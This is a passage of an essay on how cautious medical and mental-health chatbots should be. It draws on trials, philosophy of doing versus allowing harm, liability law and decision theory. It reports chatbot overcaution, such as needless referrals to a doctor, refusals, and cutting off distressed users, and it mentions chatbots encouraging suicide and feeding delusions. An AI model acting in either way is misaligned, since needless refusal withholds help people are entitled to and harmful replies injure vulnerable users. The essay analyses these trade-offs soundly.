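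A later randomised trial at Penda tested whether the AI tool improved patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Reviewers again judged diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with the tool, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had it and 2.0 per cent of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, which included no difference.

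Better decisions on paper therefore did not detectably improve health, perhaps because nearly everyone recovered anyway. For the same reason, many people who followed one of the unsafe answers that Draelos and colleagues counted might have come to no harm.

The Penda results don't apply to a patient using a chatbot alone. When experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red warnings, they judged about 4 per cent at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A clinical officer can examine the patient and disregard a bad warning, while a patient at home has to notice the mistake without help.

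### The argument that cautious answers harm anxious people

Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* that over-triage can do real damage to people with health anxiety or obsessive compulsive disorder (OCD), a condition of intrusive fears and repeated rituals such as checking or washing. A warning about a remote danger can start a round of checking symptoms. In the worst cases, the person scrubs their skin until it becomes infected, has tests they don't need, or avoids a clinic for fear of contamination. For these users, a cautious answer meant to protect their health can worsen it, which is a risk substitution or even a risk offset.

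Their evidence comes from a small test. Two members of the team who have or have had OCD wrote 21 questions based on their own worries, and the team put them to three chatbots in August 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended an unnecessary medical visit in 11 of its answers, GPT-5 in 4 and Qwen, a Chinese model, in none. In one question, the user wrote that a dog had passed very close and might have touched them. Gemini advised contacting medical authorities about rabies right away, while the other two replied that the risk was very low.

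This shows that chatbots differ in caution, but not that caution makes anyone ill. No clinician judged the answers, and the test did not measure how anxious people react to them. One of the question writers labelled the replies, and a second rater who checked ten of them agreed only moderately. The team also did not check for missed dangers, so Qwen might have scored perfectly while also underrating real emergencies.

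Guo and colleagues also cite a study in which people with high health anxiety felt worse after checking symptoms online, while people with little anxiety felt relieved. This better supports their central claim because it suggests that the same answer can help most people and hurt a minority.

Defenders of caution can argue that it still protects more people, and that missing a heart attack is worse than frightening someone for an evening. Guo and colleagues reply that this argument accepts the suffering of anxious people for the sake of everyone else's safety. They add that this minority may not be small, since studies suggest that 30 to 50 per cent of people who look up health questions online have health anxiety. They also deny that the trade-off is necessary, because a capable model could often recognise anxiety from the way a person asks and reassure that person without becoming careless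 with others.

If that is right, the tradeoff largely disappears, but only for a model that can tell anxious people from sick ones. Guo and colleagues concede that a model that does this poorly has to err towards caution, which they accept as a temporary compromise. The CARE-Bench results suggest that the compromise was still needed in 2026, at least for the models tested. Anxious people can also be seriously ill, so a chatbot that takes a worried tone as a sign of anxiety alone could dismiss the symptoms of a heart attack.

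### Whether reassurance would be better

Telling someone "you're fine" can do harm, just as an over-cautious answer can. Someone with OCD who hears that they don't have rabies feels better for a while, and that relief strengthens the habit of asking again whenever the doubt returns. Therapists therefore try to reduce reassurance-seeking, and Guo and colleagues agree that people with OCD should not use chatbots for it. They object only to leaving the whole responsibility with the user, who may have gone undiagnosed for years and may not know that asking makes things worse.

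Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Qwen were less alarming than Gemini but gave direct reassurance in more than half of their answers, compared with about a quarter of Gemini's. The researchers counted reassurance as neutral because it can also feed anxiety. A company that set out only to make its chatbot less alarming might end up feeding the anxiety with reassurance instead.

GPT-5 gave a more promising answer to a user whose chest pain doctors had examined more than 20 times and found benign. It put the risk of an emergency as low and advised against going to hospital this time, but kept a warning about new or severe symptoms. It also suggested ways to manage anxiety and recommended long-term care from a therapist and a cardiologist, which gives the person something to do about the worry besides asking again.

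The first time someone asks about the dog, it helps to tell them clearly that the risk is tiny. By the twentieth time, if nothing about the symptoms has changed, the kindest reply may be to talk about the doubt itself and decline to go over the risk again. Guo and colleagues tested only single questions, so their study can't show whether chatbots notice the repetition or what happens to users when they do.

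### Limits on individual medical advice

OpenAI offers ChatGPT Health to the public despite the clause on tailored medical advice in its terms of use. At launch, people in the European Union, Switzerland and the United Kingdom could not use it, according to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*. A Londoner with chest pain could still ask the ordinary ChatGPT.

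New York's legislature has considered a bill by Senator Kristen Gonzalez, S7263, that would make companies pay for harmful advice. Unlike the state bans on AI therapy, it covers many licensed professions, including medicine and law. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026) presents it as a measure against impersonation. She argues that a person who poses as a doctor and makes someone ill would face criminal liability, so a chatbot that claims to be a doctor should not escape all consequences.

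The bill's wording, as quoted by the law firm Dechert, goes further and bans "any substantive response, information, or advice" that licensing laws already stop unlicensed people from giving. A user could sue for actual damages, and recover legal costs if the violation was wilful. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* notes that a company could not avoid liability by telling users that the chatbot isn't human. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that courts would have to guess where information ends and professional practice begins.

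The bill is not law and would need approval from both houses and the governor. It reached the Senate floor in March 2026, and senators then amended it. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists the bill's last action as a return to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026 and still showed it as pending there in September.

A law like this would affect how cautious a company makes its chatbot. In the chest-pain example, a company might have to compensate people with heart attacks whom its chatbot kept at home, but would be much less likely to pay for needless hospital trips or for questions it declined to answer. It would have good reason to lower its threshold for sending people to hospital further than patients would want, or to stop answering such questions in New York. Supporters could reply that liability would also reward a company whose chatbot asks better questions, because it would miss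 fewer heart attacks without sending everyone to hospital. Whether better questions or more caution would cost a company less would probably depend on how courts read "substantive". If any specific answer about a person's symptoms counts, even a chatbot that asks excellent questions would expose its owner to a lawsuit whenever it gave a wrong answer.

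## Whether causing harm should count for more than withholding help

Under the risk-risk argument, a lost benefit counts as much as a harm of the same size, so a restriction that prevents 100 suicides but leads to 100 others has no net benefit. Many people would still want the restriction, because they hold a company more responsible for a death its chatbot encouraged than for one it failed to prevent. If they are right, a company might be justified in restricting its chatbot even when the restriction leads to as many deaths as it prevents.

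### Doing harm and allowing it

Everyday morality seems to give extra weight to harm a person causes. In an example from *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, five people are drowning, and a driver can reach them in time only by running over a man who has fallen in the road. Few people think the driver may kill him to save the five.

Other cases are less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two cases from the philosopher James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, but finds him already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thinks Smith behaves no worse than Jones, and concludes that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Warren Quinn replies that the distinction is more about justification than blame. Killing someone requires a much stronger reason than not saving them,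 but neither Smith nor Jones has any good reason, so they may be equally to blame.

Jeff McMahan raises a more basic doubt in a passage reproduced in *doing and allowing*. If someone refuses to kill one person and two others die as a result, an extra life is lost. McMahan finds it hard to believe that how a person acts on one occasion could matter more than the whole of that extra life.

Doctors have their own version of the principle, the duty not to harm. It can't forbid every risk of harm, because then nobody could operate. A surgeon may risk a patient's life for that patient's own benefit, with consent, but may not kill one patient to give his organs to five others. The man in the road is like the patient killed for his organs, since he gains nothing from the rescue. Drivers with airbags are more like the patient who has surgery, because airbags killed a few of them but improved almost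 every driver's chances of surviving a crash.

The harm a chatbot did to a few users would be much easier to justify if it improved every user's chances in the same way. But users' chances differ, and comforting one lonely man does not make up for feeding another man's delusions. Counting harm for more than withheld help therefore matters most when the company could have known which users its product was likely to hurt.

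### Who does the harm

A chatbot that encourages a despairing user to kill himself has done something to him. Philosophers disagree about what follows when the agent is a machine. According to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Frances Kamm thinks machines can violate a person's moral status just as people can, but that justifications based on an agent's point of view may not apply to something without experiences. Fiona Woollard thinks designers' responsibility depends partly on conventions that society has yet to establish. In practice, the company is responsible for the reply because it trained the model and offered it to the public. Its responsibility for the death is usually reduced because the user's own decision came between the reply and the death, though less so if he was delusional or 14 years old.

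When a company's chatbot declines to help, the company normally allows any harm that follows rather than causing it. But if the wording of the refusal makes the user feel rejected, as Ni and Yang suggest it can, the company has caused that distress, so it can't excuse every effect of a refusal as an omission.

A state that bans a therapy chatbot is in a different position, because it stops a willing company from helping a willing user. A lifeguard who holds back a stranger about to throw a rope to a swimmer has done more than stand by. Matthew Hanser calls this preventing people from being saved. He thinks it is morally like letting them die, but worse if the means of rescue don't belong to the person who interferes. Illinois does not own the chatbots it restricts. The lifeguard may still be right to interfere if the rope would have strangled the swimmer, so the state's case depends on evidence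 about whether the product is harmful.

The distinction is therefore a reason for a company to be cautious about what its chatbot says, but also for a legislature to hesitate before banning the service.

The legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule argue in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* that the distinction between acts and omissions is misleading when applied to governments. If each execution deters a number of murders, they argue, a government that knows this and chooses not to execute anyone has still chosen policies under which more people die. Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, calls the deterrence studies highly suspect and replies that a state's special duties don't make the murders it fails to deter equivalent to executions. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* also objects that executions are wrong because of what the state does to particular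 people, however much else it does through its policies.

A legislature has to consider the people who lose help, whichever side of this dispute is right. Under Sunstein and Vermeule's view, the government must count every death it can foresee under either policy. Even if their critics are right, the state is still accountable for blocking help that somebody else was ready to give.

### A lifeline removed and a lifeline never offered

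Philosophers use the case of a person who has leapt from a burning building to test whether removing aid causes harm or merely allows it. An enemy who pulls away the firefighter's net has killed him, but a firefighter who moves her own net to catch five other people seems only to have let him die. McMahan explains the difference by arguing that withdrawing aid merely allows harm if the person withdrawing it also provided it, and if the aid either needed their continuing effort or had not yet begun to work.

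By this test, a company that shuts down its own companion chatbot allows whatever harm follows, because the company was providing the help and would have had to keep running the service for it to continue. A state that orders the shutdown does harm to anyone the chatbot would have saved. Someone who deletes a model that a user runs on her own laptop and relies on for help also does harm.

McMahan's test leaves out reliance. Suppose two people jump, one because he can see a net and the other because he would have jumped anyway. If the owner takes the net away, the first has the stronger complaint, though the test treats both alike. A woman who has talked to a chatbot every night for a year may have stopped ringing her friends because of it. The company that encouraged this habit owes her more than it owes a teenager who has never had an account, even if both would lose the same amount of help.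 OpenAI therefore owed GPT-4o's users more care when it retired the model than it owed people who had never used it.

### Small gains to many people and one death

Even on a common scale, it is unclear whether small benefits to a great many people can outweigh a death. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two widely shared judgements. People would rather save a large number from being permanently bedridden than save one person from death, but they would rather save one person from death than spare any number of people a very minor harm. He argues that claims should be added together only if each is serious enough to compare with the claim on the other side.

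On this view, a million slightly better evenings could not justify one death, but relieving thousands of people of severe depression might. The newest meta-analysis found an average benefit of about one point on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. That could mean that everyone improved by one point, which looks minor, or that one person in ten improved by ten points, which would count. The Kai trial suggests that some people do gain a lot, since far more Kai users than waiting-list students dropped below the clinical cut-off.

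Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that most people already accept trading lives for minor benefits. They think one death is better than five million people each facing a one-in-a-million risk of dying, because that risk would be expected to kill five. They also think it is better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a headache for a day. Many people, for example, would drive to a pharmacy for painkillers despite the small risk of a fatal crash. Together, the two judgements imply that one death is better than five million headaches.

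One answer is that people who drive to the pharmacy take the risk to relieve their own headaches, which is different from sacrificing a stranger to relieve other people's. Chatbot users who want company for an evening may be like those drivers. The comparison is weaker when some users face a much higher risk than others, or when nobody has told users about the risk.

Dutta Roy (2026), in *We Need Political Philosophy for Mental Health Chatbots*, argues that benefits to many users do not justify the worst outcomes for a few who had no say in the design. He applies John Rawls's principle that inequalities are acceptable only if they make the worst-off better off. On his account, Character.AI benefited itself and its typical user while suicidal adolescents bore the burden. But the worst-off also include adolescents whom a ban leaves with nobody to talk to. Rawls's principle gives great weight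 to both groups but does not settle which policy is better.

None of this is needed if the benefit is a prevented suicide, because the harm and the benefit are then both measured in lives. The difficulty in that case is the lack of evidence about how many suicides chatbots prevent.

### Victims with names

Bereaved parents can testify about a child a chatbot harmed. People who lost help because of a restriction usually can't be identified, and they may not know that the chatbot would have helped them. Sunstein and Vermeule suspect that human cognition keeps people from taking such "statistical lives" seriously enough.

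When a legislature writes a rule, it can't identify the people who will be harmed or the people who will be denied help, so being identifiable is a poor reason to give either group's lives more weight. It does matter who the victims are after the harm, because a court can compensate an injured person or a bereaved family. It also matters during an emergency. If a woman says she will kill herself tonight, whoever hears her has a duty to her that they don't have to the unidentified people counted in a forecast.

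### Autonomy and paternalism

Some objections to restriction, such as the charge of paternalism, don't depend on comparing lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with people against their will to make them better off. The interference can be indirect, as when a state stops manufacturers from making cigarettes to protect smokers. The Illinois act works this way, by penalising the seller of AI therapy rather than the user.

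The philosopher Jessica Flanigan argues against this kind of law for medicines in Cato Unbound's *Respect Patients’ Choices to Self-Medicate* (2017). Doctors must let competent patients refuse treatment, even when refusing will kill them. She thinks the same reasons support a right to buy unapproved drugs. Patients usually know best how a risk fits into their lives, and medical experts have no special authority on whether a risk is worth taking, because that is a value judgement. Even a patient who chooses badly has a right to make decisions about her own body. Flanigan adds that a state can violate this right by threatening only the provider, just as a ban on performing abortions restricts women who face no penalty themselves.

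She also reverses the usual ranking of harms. She argues that a death caused by a rule that blocks access to a drug is morally worse than a death caused by the drug, because an informed adult can consent to the drug's dangers but nobody consents to the rule's.

Two bioethicists reply in the same issue of Cato Unbound. Alison Bateman-House argues that autonomy is only one principle, alongside justice and the duty to do good. Craig Klugman points out that patients lack the training to choose between therapies and, when ill, often lack the time to learn. In a review of Flanigan's book, also titled *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, Anomaly questions her claim that officials who block drugs kill patients. Anomaly argues that some people die and others live under any set of rules, including building codes and traffic laws, and that citizens may still have good reason to accept rules that benefit most people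 most of the time.

Flanigan's argument applies only partly to chatbots. It is strongest against a law that stops an informed adult from using a tested product such as Therabot. It is weaker for general-purpose chatbots, because nobody can give users a reliable estimate of the risk they are accepting. It also doesn't oblige OpenAI to answer anyone, since the right she defends is only against government interference.

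### Children, people in crisis and people who are misled

John Stuart Mill thought that anyone who interferes with an adult must justify it, but that with children, anyone who objects to interference must justify the objection. Dutta Roy similarly argues that a 14-year-old who clicks through the terms of service has consented only in form. The argument from autonomy is therefore weak for young children, though stronger for a 17-year-old. But a child who can't validly consent to a chatbot may still be better off with it. The child's welfare becomes the main question, so the comparison of risks matters even more.

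Many adults would agree in advance to let someone interfere with them during a suicidal crisis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism gives a version of this argument: people know they are prone to depression, so they would accept a short intervention to find out whether they are depressed and try to treat it. This argument supports withholding lethal doses from a man who has said he wants to die, and urging him to call someone. It gives much less support to ending the conversation, which neither finds out what is wrong nor treats it, and none to permanently banning emotional conversation for everyone.

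Mill's example of a damaged bridge applies to users who misunderstand what a chatbot is. If a man is about to step onto the bridge and can't understand a warning, a bystander may hold him back until it is clear that he knows the danger. Soft paternalists accept only this limited interference and would then let him decide. They could support laws that require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine and forbid it to pose as a licensed therapist. A user who still wants to talk after learning the truth is making an informed choice. Disclosure may not work for someone with the delusion that the chatbot is sentient, because he may not believe the notice. His need for more protection justifies limiting how the chatbot responds to delusions, but it doesn't justify refusing every informed adult.

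### Why institutions notice one error more than the other

An official who thought causing harm and withholding help were equally bad would still have reasons to worry more about causing harm. The standard example is drug approval by the FDA. *Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes approving a harmful drug as a highly visible mistake that can end an official's career, while keeping a useful one from patients is usually a "nonevent". *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market advocacy group FEE, describes the victims of delay as buried in an "invisible graveyard" because they appear to have died of their illnesses.

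GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1980), a report by the US Congress's auditors, examined 132 drug applications submitted in 1975. The FDA had approved 69 of them by May 1979, after an average of 20 months. Propranolol, an important treatment for high blood pressure, became available in Britain more than seven years before it did in the United States. FDA officials told the auditors that congressional hearings critical of the agency in the late 1960s and early 1970s had made it very cautious.

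The pressure can also be towards approval. By the time of the report, those officials thought Congress was pushing for more approvals. The Epilepsy Foundation of America, an organised patient group, had also made the harm from delay visible and persuaded the FDA to give higher priority to sodium valproate, an epilepsy drug available in Switzerland about six years earlier. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter describes how investors and patient groups press the agency as its review deadlines approach, and he wants Congress to pay more attention to the quality of reviews. Nobody knows how large such effects are overall, and a scoping paper reported by RAPS (2026), an organisation for regulatory professionals, found outside influence on FDA decisions difficult to measure.

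Whether the FDA is too strict depends on the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what risk of approving a useless drug would minimise the combined harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones. The usual limit is 2.5 per cent. By this analysis, that was far too strict for pancreatic cancer, which had no existing therapy and for which the best limit was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best limit was 1.2 to 1.5 per cent, so the usual standard was too lax.

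The same reasoning suggests that regulators should accept more uncertainty about a chatbot for people who have no other help. But a chatbot can also make someone's condition worse, and the study's figures don't apply to that case.

A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, whereas millions of people were using ChatGPT for support before any legislature considered the matter. Chatbot companies also earn money when people use their products, while the FDA earns no profit from a successful drug. This gives the companies a commercial reason to avoid needless refusals, as well as a legal and reputational reason to avoid blame for a death. Legislators face only the pressure to avoid blame, unless users who lose help organise as the epilepsy patients did.

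### Whether liability makes chatbots safer or less useful

Companies already have more to lose from causing harm than from withholding help, and lawsuits widen the gap. Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, argue that the threat of lawsuits will hurt distressed users. Companies can't prevent every suicide or predict which conversation someone will later connect to a death. A company that fears being sued over any conversation will push the 988 crisis line at every sign of distress or cut users off. It will also invest less in detecting suicidal users, because new research may create new legal risks. Miers and Yeh say that social media companies responded to similar pressure by hiding or banning discussions of suicide, which drove those discussions to places with less oversight.

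They suggest that lawmakers consider a shield like Section 230, the American law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* explains that, before Section 230, a court ruling had exposed a service that moderated its users' posts to more liability than one that did nothing, so the safest legal advice was not to moderate. By the same reasoning, a shield for chatbots would stop the law from penalising companies that try to help. Techdirt adds that Miers and Yeh don't want to let chatbots impersonate therapists or let companies escape all accountability.

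Their account of the incentive is plausible. A family can sue over a chatbot that encouraged a suicide, but someone whom a chatbot refused to help would struggle to show that the company had a legal duty to help them. New York's bill could make medical chatbots too cautious for much the same reason.

So far, there is little evidence that liability is having this effect on conversations about suicide. Most of the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested offered to keep talking, and newer versions pushed referrals less, even though California's duty to refer had been law for almost a year and OpenAI was facing many lawsuits. The prediction could still be right, because companies worried about liability might restrict conversations through the extra filters in their consumer apps, which the test left out. Miers and Yeh's evidence of benefit is also weak, because it comes from the 30 Replika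 users and a survey in which young people rated chatbot advice as helpful.

Supporters of liability have a good answer to the claim about incentives. A company that pays for the harm its product causes has a reason to look for a safer design, and a chatbot that refuses everyone is rarely the most profitable option. The company could make the chatbot less flattering, or train it to notice when a user's beliefs are becoming delusional. In an ordinary negligence case, a family has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A company that can show it handled a conversation carefully has a defence, though it may still spend a lot in court.

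Unlike a liability shield, lawsuits can also compensate injured people and force companies to disclose internal records, which researchers and legislators otherwise rarely see.

Another weakness of the comparison with Section 230 is that the law protects websites that carry other people's words, whereas a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product. A website that leaves up a cruel post allows harm, but a company whose chatbot writes a cruel message is much closer to doing harm. Anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it should be reluctant to give chatbot companies the same protection. A safe harbour, which would protect only companies that meet set standards, is easier to defend than blanket protection.

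People on every side of this dispute have something to gain. A shield would save AI companies money, and long conversations help them keep customers. Licensed therapists could lose work to software, as Illinois officials acknowledged when the state passed its ban. Plaintiffs want compensation and often want to spare other families, while their lawyers may profit from a large award. Dutta Roy, who calls for stricter oversight, works for Kaiser Permanente, a health-care organisation that develops and uses AI, though he writes in a personal capacity. None of this shows that anyone's argument is wrong. But people whom a chatbot has turned away usually can't pay someone to make their case, as companies, professional associations and law firms can.

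## How to choose when the evidence on both sides is weak

Two legislators can agree on how much worse it is to cause a death than to fail to prevent one and still disagree about whether to restrict a chatbot, because neither knows how many deaths it causes or prevents. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing under such uncertainty. These rules can lead to opposite policies from the same figures, so it helps to apply each one to the same case.

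### An invented case

Suppose a company must decide whether its chatbot may talk with users about suicidal feelings. In this invented example, allowing these conversations prevents between 0 and 30 serious events, such as suicide attempts that need hospital treatment, and causes between 1 and 20 for every 100,000 users each year. Both ranges are measured against restricting the conversations, so restriction scores zero. The table shows the four extreme combinations, with a plus sign for fewer events overall.

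| Events averted | Events caused | Net effect of permitting | Shortfall if the company permits | Shortfall if it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | +29 | 0 | 29 |
| 30 | 20 | +10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 20 | −20 | 20 | 0 |

The net effect is between −20 and +29. In decision theory, regret is how much worse the company's choice turns out than the better option would have been.

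### Expected value

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The company has no probabilities, so it has to supply some. The simplest assumption is that every number in each range is equally likely and that the two numbers are independent. The averages are then the midpoints of the ranges:

- events averted: (0 + 30) ÷ 2 = 15
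- events caused: (1 + 20) ÷ 2 = 10.5
- net effect: 15 − 10.5 = +4.5

Permission does better by 4.5 events per 100,000 users, but under the same assumptions there is a 35 per cent chance that it does more harm than good.

This calculation counts a caused event and an averted one equally. Anyone who gives caused harm extra weight can multiply the 10.5 by that weight. The two sides balance at a weight of 15 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.43. A fairly small moral disagreement is therefore enough to change the policy. Someone who thinks a caused event is 1.5 times as bad as one the company failed to avert would restrict, while someone who thinks it is 1.33 times as bad would permit.

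### Maximin

A company that doesn't trust invented probabilities could compare only the worst outcomes, using maximin, the rule behind Gardiner's defence of precaution. The worst outcome of permission is −20 and the worst outcome of restriction is 0, so maximin favours restriction.

That result depends on the assumption that restriction is harmless. If restriction could instead cause up to 25 events, because some blocked users move to less careful chatbots, its worst outcome is −25. That is worse than permission's −20, so maximin favours permission. The rule gives an advantage to whichever option's dangers have been studied least, which is close to Sunstein's objection to strong precaution.

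Maximin also gives planners little reason to learn from data. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) calls it "ultra-pessimistic" and proves that in a broad class of problems, a planner can satisfy maximin by keeping the status quo whatever the data show. Acting on data can't raise the worst possible result above the one the status quo guarantees. In such a problem, a regulator using maximin would have no reason to consult the trials of Therabot or Kai.

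### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. The rule picks the option whose largest possible shortfall, compared with the better choice, is smallest. That shortfall is 20 events if the company permits and 29 if it restricts, so the rule favours permission.

Maximin compares only the worst outcome of each option, so it leaves out the 29 events that permission might avert. Minimax regret counts them as a possible loss from restriction, which makes it a natural rule for anyone who thinks wrongful restriction and wrongful permission are equally serious mistakes.

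Expected value and minimax regret both favour permission here, but they shouldn't count as two separate arguments for it. With equal probabilities, the expected value is the midpoint of the range from −20 to +29. Minimax regret favours permission because 29 is larger than 20, which is also why the midpoint is above zero. The two rules will therefore always agree in a case built this way, and the same weight, about 1.43, reverses both.

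### Dividing the users

A company doesn't have to treat all its users alike. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009), the economist Charles Manski gives a formula for how many people should get an uncertain option when the alternative is known. If the uncertain option's best result is U, its worst is L and the known option's result is W, the share is:

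(U − W) ÷ (U − L) = (29 − 0) ÷ (29 + 20) = 29/49, or about 59 per cent

The formula balances the two possible mistakes. If the chatbot turns out as badly as it can, the shortfall is 20 events times the share of users who have the chatbot. If it turns out as well as it can, the shortfall is 29 events times the share who don't have it. When 29/49 of users have the chatbot, both shortfalls are about 11.8 events, so dividing the users this way cuts the largest possible shortfall from 20, the figure if every user had it, to 11.8.

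Dividing users between permission and refusal limits the worst mistake but doesn't improve the average result. Permitting 59 per cent of users has an expected value of about +2.7, compared with +4.5 for permitting everyone. Manski illustrates the choice with an imaginary fatal disease that has two treatments. Only one works, and nobody knows which. If officials give everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If they give each treatment to half the people, exactly half survive. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy.

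One objection to division is that it treats similar people differently. Manski replies that everyone has the same chance beforehand, and that society accepts random selection for jury service, tax audits and clinical trials. This reply is less comforting for a suicidal user excluded by the lottery than for someone picked for an audit. Clinical trial participants have also agreed to take part.

The stronger argument for division is that it produces evidence. If the company assigns users by chance, it can compare the two groups and adjust the shares. In an example Manski invented, a school district first gives a summer programme to 32.5 per cent of pupils about to enter high school. As results arrive, the formula raises the share to 40, 50 and 70 per cent, and finally to everyone. *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval* similarly suggests partial marketing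 of a new drug while long-term trials continue.

Manski also quotes the old idea that American states can serve as laboratories for policy. Illinois bans AI therapy while other states allow it, which creates a rough version of this experiment. But the states were not assigned their policies at random, so they differ in many other ways, and a person in Illinois can still open ChatGPT. A company would learn much more by randomly choosing which willing users get access, provided the excluded users didn't switch to another chatbot.

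### What better evidence would be worth

The equal probabilities used to calculate expected value also give an upper limit on the value of research. If the company knew the true numbers, it would permit when the net effect was positive and restrict when it was negative. Compared with always permitting, it would gain only when the net effect was negative, by avoiding the excess harm.

Suppose permission causes 12 events. The chance that it averts fewer than 12 is 12 ÷ 30, or 40 per cent, and when it does, the average gap is 6. The avoidable harm is therefore 0.4 × 6, or 2.4 events. For any number of caused events, c, the same steps give:

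(c ÷ 30) × (c ÷ 2) = c² ÷ 60

The average of c² between 1 and 20 is about 140.3. Dividing by 60 gives the value of perfect information, about 2.3 events a year per 100,000 users. For a service with 10 million users, that is about 234 events a year, which would justify an expensive study. A real study would be worth less, because it would leave some uncertainty.

The company can also use this figure to decide whether to restrict the conversations while it waits for the study. Restricting for a year gives up an expected 4.5 events, and perfect information then gains 2.3 a year. The gain makes up for the loss only if the better policy lasts at least about two years. If the company can learn just as much while permitting the conversations, it avoids this loss.

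The expected value of permission is +4.5 however help and harm are related, but the value of information depends heavily on the assumption that they are independent. They may instead rise together, for instance because both depend on how openly people confide in the chatbot. If they rise exactly in step, the net effect can only lie between −1 and +10, and perfect information is worth less than 0.1 events. If the chatbots that help most also harm least, perfect information is worth about 4.1 events. Finding out how help and harm are related could therefore show whether a larger study is worth paying for.

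More data will not always settle the matter. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) distinguishes sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows, from what economists call an identification problem, which a larger sample can't fix. A trial of Therabot with a million participants would measure Therabot's effect very precisely, but it would not show how ChatGPT affects the same people.

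Montiel Olea and colleagues study a comparable case, in which a policymaker must rely on results from other countries. If even the most similar country may differ from hers by a lot relative to the statistical error in its results, one solution under minimax regret uses only that country's result. She then gives the policy to only part of her population, unless the result is clearly good or clearly bad.

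### Why no rule is neutral

Treating every number as equally likely still assumes something, because it depends on how one describes the quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* uses an argument by Chandler to show that equal probabilities for a quantity X imply unequal probabilities for 1/X, although both describe the same thing.

In the invented case, permission causes between 1 and 20 events per 100,000 users, which is the same as one event for every 5,000 to 100,000 users. If the company treats every number between 5,000 and 100,000 as equally likely, the average number of caused events per 100,000 users falls from 10.5 to about 3.2, even though the evidence hasn't changed. The expected value of permission rises from +4.5 to about +11.8, and a caused event would have to count nearly five times as much as an averted one to reverse the verdict.

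Minimax regret needs no probabilities, but its result can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the company could also block its chatbot and connect every user directly to a telephone counsellor. If distressed people do better with human help, the telephone plan averts 15 events, while permission causes a net 20. If they avoid human help, the telephone plan causes 25 events, while permission averts a net 29. The largest shortfall from the best option is now 54 for the telephone plan, 35 for permission and still 29 for restriction. Adding the telephone plan therefore changes the rule's choice from permission to restriction, even though the rule ranks that plan last.

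Even one decision rule may not give a single answer. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when data leave enough doubt about which option is better, infinitely many ways of acting on them can satisfy minimax regret, and two of these may recommend different policies after the same result. They also show that, in the problems they study, no way of using the data does at least as well as another in every possible situation and better in some, so this comparison can't rule out even eccentric policies.

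Manski accepts that when neither option is certain to be better, a policymaker can call a choice reasonable but not optimal. In the invented case, most of the disagreement is about whether a caused event counts more than 1.43 times as much as an averted one, and whether restriction is harmless. The first question is moral and the second is mainly factual, and debating them is more useful than debating whether to be "cautious".

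### When nobody can supply a probability

Some people would object that the company should not have invented probabilities at all. Imprecise probability is a more modest approach, in which a person holds a range or set of probabilities instead of a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares two coins. One has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody has tossed the other. Someone who had to give a single probability of heads would say 50 per cent for both, although only the first figure has evidence behind it. With imprecise probabilities, they could say 50 per cent for the first coin and give a range of 0 to 100 per cent for the second.

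Each estimate in the set is definite and fits the evidence. Suppose the most pessimistic is that permission would avert 10 events and cause 14, and the most optimistic is that it would avert 20 and cause 7. The expected net number of events averted then ranges from −4 to +13. If every estimate were positive, the company could choose permission with some confidence. Since the estimates differ on whether permission would avert more events than it causes, the evidence doesn't rank the two policies.

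Critics say this leads to paralysis, and defenders answer that it describes the situation accurately. A more practical worry is that a person could miss a sure gain over several decisions. The philosopher Adam Elga describes two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. A person with no idea of the bias might refuse each bet, but taking both guarantees a gain of 5. Elga thought this showed that beliefs should be precise. He later acknowledged that at least one rule for imprecise probabilities forbids refusing both bets.

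Regulators could make the same mistake. Suppose two therapy chatbots apply for approval, one gentle and one blunt, and nobody knows which manner suits distressed people. The chatbot with the right manner will avert 15 events and the other will cause 10. A regulator who considers each application alone may reject both as unproven, although approving both would certainly avert 5 events overall.

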